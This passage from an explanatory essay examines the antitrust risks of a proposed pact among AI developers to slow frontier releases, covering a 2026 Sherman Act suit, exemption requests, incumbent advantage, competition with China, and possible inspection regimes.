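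On September 18, 2026, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), their complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, including Amodei's first essay on pacing and Altman's reply. A complaint isn't proof, and general support for going slower is weaker evidence of collusion than a shared timetable would be. But the public statements a developer could use to reassure rivals can also be used against it in court.

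Safety may be a poor defence for an agreement between competitors. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected the public. One antitrust expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling may stop courts from weighing safety against harm to competition.

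In the earlier example of a two-firm race with harm to the public, users lose an average of 0.6 units of benefit while the firms wait for a perfect test, but waiting prevents 4 units of harm. A court that considered only what customers lose from slower competition would count the lost benefit and ignore the prevented harm.

Even a small legal risk could deter a useful agreement. In the $100 million market, each firm earns $10 million more when both wait than when both rush. The plaintiffs are seeking triple damages. If a firm saw a 5% chance of paying $240 million ($80 million tripled), its expected cost would be $12 million, more than the $10 million gain. Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so the firms could not rely on a deposit to penalize a firm that broke the agreement.

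Firms would probably be legally safer agreeing on how to test than on when to release. If each firm runs the same test and releases whenever its model passes, they still compete on speed, and the common standard makes cheating easier to detect. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits the antitrust damages that joint research ventures and standards bodies can owe to actual losses, provided they notify the government. It could cover shared work on tests, but probably not an agreement to delay releases.

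Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. They seem unlikely to get one. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want exemptions while lobbying for new rules. Senator Josh Hawley has also ruled out supporting an exemption.

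Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption too, but many wanted official guidance. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would help firms that fear a government challenge, but it would not stop customers from suing.

### Incumbents and outsiders

An agreement on safety can also protect the firms that write it. A $10 million test costs 1% of revenue for a firm that earns $1 billion, but half for one that earns $20 million. Established firms could also choose tests that their own models pass easily. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", and one of the Chamber's experts warns that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harm competition.

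In the University of Chicago's article, Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may also want common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A request for an exemption is consistent with both motives, so it makes more sense to judge the terms than the firms' motives. A published test that any firm can use, with help for small firms that can't afford it, gives incumbents less protection than a private deal on release dates.

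Firms outside an agreement could take the lead while its members wait. If a head start is valuable enough, one determined outsider can break up the agreement. The danger is smaller if the outsider is far behind, or if being first matters less than firms think. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* cites research suggesting that late entrants often do better than early ones.

Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most. A six-week delay by all US developers would use about a quarter of a six-month lead, and four would use nearly all of it. A lead that short leaves room for a few extra weeks of tests before a major release, but not for a long pause.

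Lifland thinks weeks are far too short. He argues that making the risks of superintelligence very small would take many years of slowdown, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the two countries negotiate. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, but supports coordination with China on safety.

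Such an agreement would need inspections, because each country would have to know what the other was training and testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a precedent from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. Software is easier to hide than missiles, but the large data centres used to train the most capable models are not.
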